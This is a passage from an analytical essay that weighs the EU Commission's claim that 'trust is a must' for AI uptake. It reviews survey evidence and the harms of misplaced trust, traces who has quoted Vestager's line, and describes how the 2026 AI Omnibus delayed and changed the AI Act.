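Other results fit the Commission's argument less well. In a US survey by Zhang and Dafoe, also in the review, people's trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported developing it. Usefulness matters too, since a firm may trust an AI product and still have no use for it. One study of employees in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that usefulness predicted adoption better than ease of use did.

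A survey finding that people who trust AI use it more cannot show that trust came first. People may come to trust AI by using it, or technical education may make them both more trusting and more likely to use it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) also stress, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. A single survey question about AI in general would hide, for example, that someone trusts a translation program but would refuse an automated diagnosis.

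Use of AI can also grow while trust stays low. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, since people may follow a system's output because their organisation's procedures leave them little choice. An office worker uses the software her employer has installed, and someone claiming benefits cannot switch to another welfare office. Both may use AI without trusting it. Use could rise because managers found that AI saves money, so a rise would not be evidence that the rules had earned anyone's trust.

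The Commission could answer that use without trust does not last. Laux and colleagues give two examples from public services. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and Danish authorities profiled families to find vulnerable children. Both projects drew widespread criticism and ended. On this view, AI can spread without trust, but a scandal may then end its use. This claim is weaker than "trust is a must" but easier to defend.

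### When more trust does harm

The customer who invests based on the chatbot's invented figures would be better off trusting the chatbot less. Misplaced trust can also harm others, because it weakens the checks that would expose a fault. Laux and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from humans. If a biased CV sorter carries an official mark, a rejected applicant may blame her own record, and the recruiter may stop looking for errors.

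Trust can rise for bad reasons. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), people sometimes trust a system because it gives them the illusion of an explanation, whereas an explanation that reveals errors should lower their trust. A firm could abuse human oversight in the same way by employing someone to approve whatever its program recommends. The public might feel reassured even though nothing had changed.

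Chiara Toscano, another contributor to the volume by Bogucki and colleagues, concludes that the EU should build its rules on "institutionalised distrust". Lawmakers would assume that developers and employers may abuse AI and would require checks on them, so that the public could rely on AI without doing so blindly. Regulators who took this seriously would sometimes want trust to fall. If an audit found that a popular hiring program discriminated against women, publishing the result should drive employers away from it, so a law that worked might reduce the use of AI.

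## Who has invoked the line or its argument since, and for what?

Few writers seem to have quoted Vestager's sentence since the launch, and those who did agreed with it. Official websites still carry it, mainly because they reprint the 2021 press release. Apart from those pages and the news coverage, three uses are known, two of them from the same project. There may be more, particularly in academic papers, where an opening quotation is easy to miss. Many more people have argued about trust and the AI Act without mentioning the sentence, mostly in the dispute over the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that delayed parts of the Act.

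### Quotations of the sentence

TIGTech, a project on how those who govern technology can earn public trust, has made the fullest use of the line. Its director, Hilary Sutcliffe, opened Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) with it and added, "She is right." TIGTech's short blog post *If ‘trust is a must’ what do AI regulators have to do* also quotes the line and endorses it just as strongly.

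Sutcliffe argued that people must trust the regulators as well as the technology. She cited a 2020 review by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in which trust in the rules governing technology was the best predictor of whether people thought digital technology had a role in the response to COVID-19. It was a better predictor than age, education, worry about the pandemic and even the belief that the technology would work.

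This supports the Commission's argument better than most surveys do, because it links rules to acceptance. But people who like technology may also think well of the rules for it, and the review measured opinions during an emergency, not whether people used the technology.

Sutcliffe then said that regulators must enforce the law visibly and become better known. She doubted that the proposed fines would be enough, since companies have often treated even large fines as a cost of doing business. In a British survey by PA Consulting, 82 per cent of people felt more protected when they had heard of the regulator. Becoming well known is a demanding goal for regulators enforcing the AI Act in Germany, where most people had not heard of the law itself.

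Finally, she wanted citizens to take part in the ethical judgements, and objected that the draft gave people no substantial way to challenge an AI system. The adopted Act does let anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. She writes favourably of the slogan but is fairly critical of the draft it was used to promote.

Raconteur, a British business publication, used the sentence to recommend that companies adopt explainable AI, which gives reasons people can follow. Vestager was defending a law, but her words serve equally well as advice to buyers because they do not mention regulation.

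Critics seem not to have quoted the sentence. When the Commission proposed to delay the Act, rights groups could have used the sentence against it, but neither their 2025 open letter nor AlgorithmWatch's 2026 summary of their case quotes it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who criticised the Act from the opposite side, does not quote it either.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

Many companies thought that postponing binding rules would help AI spread. Vestager's argument implies that it would not, because the rules create the trust that leads people to use AI. In the EU AI Champions Initiative's *Stop the Clock*, an open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners, business leaders praised Europe's balance between regulation and innovation and asked for a pause. Companies argued that the technical standards were late. These standards turn a legal duty, such as "accuracy", into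 something a developer can test, and a developer that follows them can presume it complies with the law.

Opponents replied on 9 July 2025 in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed it. They blamed industry for most of the delay in writing the standards, and argued that reopening the Act would undermine consumer trust and call into question Europe's "real competitive advantage", which they took to be putting consumers and fundamental rights first. Vestager had made much the same argument for the Act in 2021, and the signatories were now using it against the Commission.

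The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explained that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only when standards and other support were available, with a delay of at most 16 months. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that talks between Parliament and the member states then broke down, mainly over machinery and medical devices.

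The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in June. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, it came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk obligations would have started to apply.

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorters | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
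| Obligations for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

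The law also changed what some of the rules require. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements under the separate machinery law. It can also limit how the Act applies to medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft where the law for that sector already has similar requirements. The Omnibus also created an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to small firms.

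The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported that the Commission defended the deal as a way to boost innovation and protect citizens. The ban supports the claim about protection. The case for delay is also reasonable, since a rule that developers don't know how to follow may do little to make their products trustworthy. But the final law has Parliament's fixed dates, so the obligations will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

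### Too little protection, or still too many rules?

Before the final votes, Amnesty International (2026) and eight partner organisations urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. They call it a "rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" in their joint analysis, which AlgorithmWatch, one of the partners, summarises in *The AI Omnibus*. The summary is mostly about rights and accountability and does not repeat the 2025 letter's argument about consumer trust.

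The objection to the delay is that if, for example, a CV sorter wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, its maker will not yet have had to meet the Act's rules on data, documentation or human oversight. Data protection and discrimination laws will apply to the case, but the Commission itself still says on its website that existing law is not enough.

The changes to the rules on machinery and public registration may matter for longer because they don't expire. A warehouse machine may set the pace of work and monitor the people beside it without injuring anyone. AlgorithmWatch and its partners doubt that machinery law will cover these effects, though it may deal well with physical danger. Their doubt has some basis, since the provision for extra requirements refers to health and safety but not to other rights.

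The registration rule applies to developers who decide that a product in a high-risk field, such as recruitment, is not itself high-risk. The Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register such products in a public database. Under the final law they still have to, but they provide less information, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a developer that has classified its product wrongly. This affects trust as well as rights, because the public has to rely on the developer's judgement and now has less information to check it against.

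The groups also object to a new exception that lets developers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. This objection is harder to judge, because a company may be unable to tell whether its CV sorter disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows the ethnicity of some applicants. But applicants might reasonably distrust a company that collects such data, even for a good purpose.

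Their broadest complaint is that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because companies that dislike a future EU law can then treat the years before it takes effect as a second chance to weaken it. They add that the Commission did no proper impact assessment. The Commission's estimates for the original Act did not quantify trust or uptake, so nobody had a good figure for how much the delay would reduce either.

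In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the Act still overregulates high-risk AI. The standards have to work for fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless for another. Few independent bodies can certify a product under several EU laws at once. Firms that join a sandbox and follow its plan in good faith avoid fines, but remain liable for any harm they cause and receive no tax relief.

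She also criticises the computing threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, because only a few leading developers can say confidently whether they have crossed it. This objection is weaker than the others, since those developers are the most likely to cross it. Most of her examples show that the rules are unclear or hard to apply, not that there are too many of them. More guidance and more certifiers might solve much of this without removing any protection.

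Raposo thinks the formula of trustworthy AI works only if the EU promotes innovation as well as protecting rights, and that trustworthy AI "was never going to emerge simply from adding more rules". She also thinks complicated rules favour companies that have the money and lawyers to handle them, and may protect people less well if authorities apply them inconsistently. She still approves of the ban on intimate images, because it prohibits a specific harm. The lobbying watchdog The Good Lobby (2026) raised a similar concern in September. It recalled the Act's promise that clear rules would create trust, and suggested that the Omnibus might have made matters more complicated.

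Many businesses were also unhappy with the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and that firms called the effort too slow, too costly and too complicated. Their complaints covered about a dozen packages, in fields from defence to agriculture, so they are weak evidence of what businesses thought of the AI Omnibus in particular. In October 2026, entrepreneurs and scientists from across the EU put "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities in an open letter to Europe's leaders, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), so they evidently did not think the Omnibus had solved the problem.

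### Who still argues from trust?

The European Commission still invokes the argument. In 2021 it promised that the law "will make sure" Europeans can trust AI, and on its current page about the AI Act it writes that the Act "ensures" they can. The present tense is premature, because the obligations meant to make CV-sorting software trustworthy do not apply until December 2027.

Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President now responsible for technology, uses the argument more loosely. In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (June 2026), she described success in five years as stronger European industries in AI, chips, quantum computing and cybersecurity, with businesses using their products. She wanted to make sure that "people can trust our technologies". Her "our" suggests that she was thinking of European products, for which trust would be a selling point, whereas Vestager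 was talking about artificial intelligence in general.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, made the commercial argument openly in January 2026. In *Apply AI Strategy*, the committee backed the Commission's plan to encourage firms and public bodies to consider AI first when making strategic decisions. It said Europe should make reliability and trustworthiness its "defining strengths" while others competed on speed and scale. Miroslav Hajnoš, who helped to write the committee's opinion, called AI "a tool, not an end in itself", a phrase closer to Breton's line in the 2021 press release than to Vestager's.

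At the same debate, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also called trustworthy AI Europe's competitive advantage. He compared it with Airbus aircraft and the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, two European successes that buyers value for their reliability. But he also said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Europe's best models had a few million at most. Those figures count against the argument, at least for chatbots. Either people already trust ChatGPT enough to use it, or they care less about trust than about price, convenience and what the product can do. The comparison with Airbus may work better for AI sold to hospitals and airlines, which buy differently because a failure can kill people.

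### Vestager after leaving office

Vestager later explained to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, how AI rules might help Europe compete. Meta was withholding its latest Llama model from Europe at the time. She said European public authorities are big potential customers for AI but would be scared off if a system might discriminate among citizens. Rules that removed this fear would be "market-creating", and she saw smaller European companies moving into the market, though she admitted that it was "still nascent". In remarks reported by MLex, a regulatory news service, she called the AI Act an "excellent start" and said that AI that people trusted could create "a market that equals nothing on this planet".

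Vestager continued to defend regulation after leaving the Commission. In November 2025, when the United States was offering tariff relief in return for softer enforcement, she told Euronews (2025) that the EU must stand by its digital rules. She was referring to the EU's laws on digital markets and online services, so the interview does not show what she thought of the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed days before.

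By September 2026, Vestager was publicly worried about a different problem, that AI would leave Europe dependent on others. She sat on the Senior Expert Council behind *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a set of proposals edited by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center. The German economist Monika Schnitzer convened the project. Its contributors warn that the wealth and power AI creates will by default end up outside Europe. According to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), they fear that the EU will become irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals" (translated from German).

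*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is weak evidence of Vestager's own opinions, because it is explicitly not a consensus document and a contributor need not agree with all of it. Her own remarks are better evidence. She said in a statement, "We cannot allow Europe to become a playground for foreign powers" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). She told the Danish business daily Børsen that she thought the window would close in three to five years (Madsen, 2026, *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm*). She said that was not long for Europe to build and develop enough to become a different kind of customer than it is today.

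The group wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. Europe would have to more than triple its capacity, because the world total is growing. If that total doubled by 2030, Europe would need six times what it has now. Cuomo (2026) reports in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* that the Commission announced a plan with the same 15 per cent target on 30 November 2026. The shared figure does not prove that the Commission took the idea from Vestager's group.

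The strategy focuses on guaranteed access to the most capable foreign models, because building rivals in Europe would be extremely expensive. Under the strategy, European countries would also use the leverage they already have, above all ASML's machines, which chipmakers elsewhere need. Europe would still buy AI from abroad, including from America, but its suppliers would have a reason not to cut it off.

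This is not a retreat from "trust is a must". The strategy leaves out how to spread the use of AI and how to keep its development human-centric, the two subjects closest to the 2021 argument, but it describes both as important. Vestager is still concerned with Europe's competitiveness. In 2021 she expected standards to help secure it by making people and public bodies willing to use AI, but in 2026 she stressed computing power, chips and bargaining strength, which rules on trustworthy AI do not supply.

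The two positions can conflict. If the AI Act leads hospitals and ministries to use more AI, and the best systems are still American, its success will make Europe more dependent on the United States.
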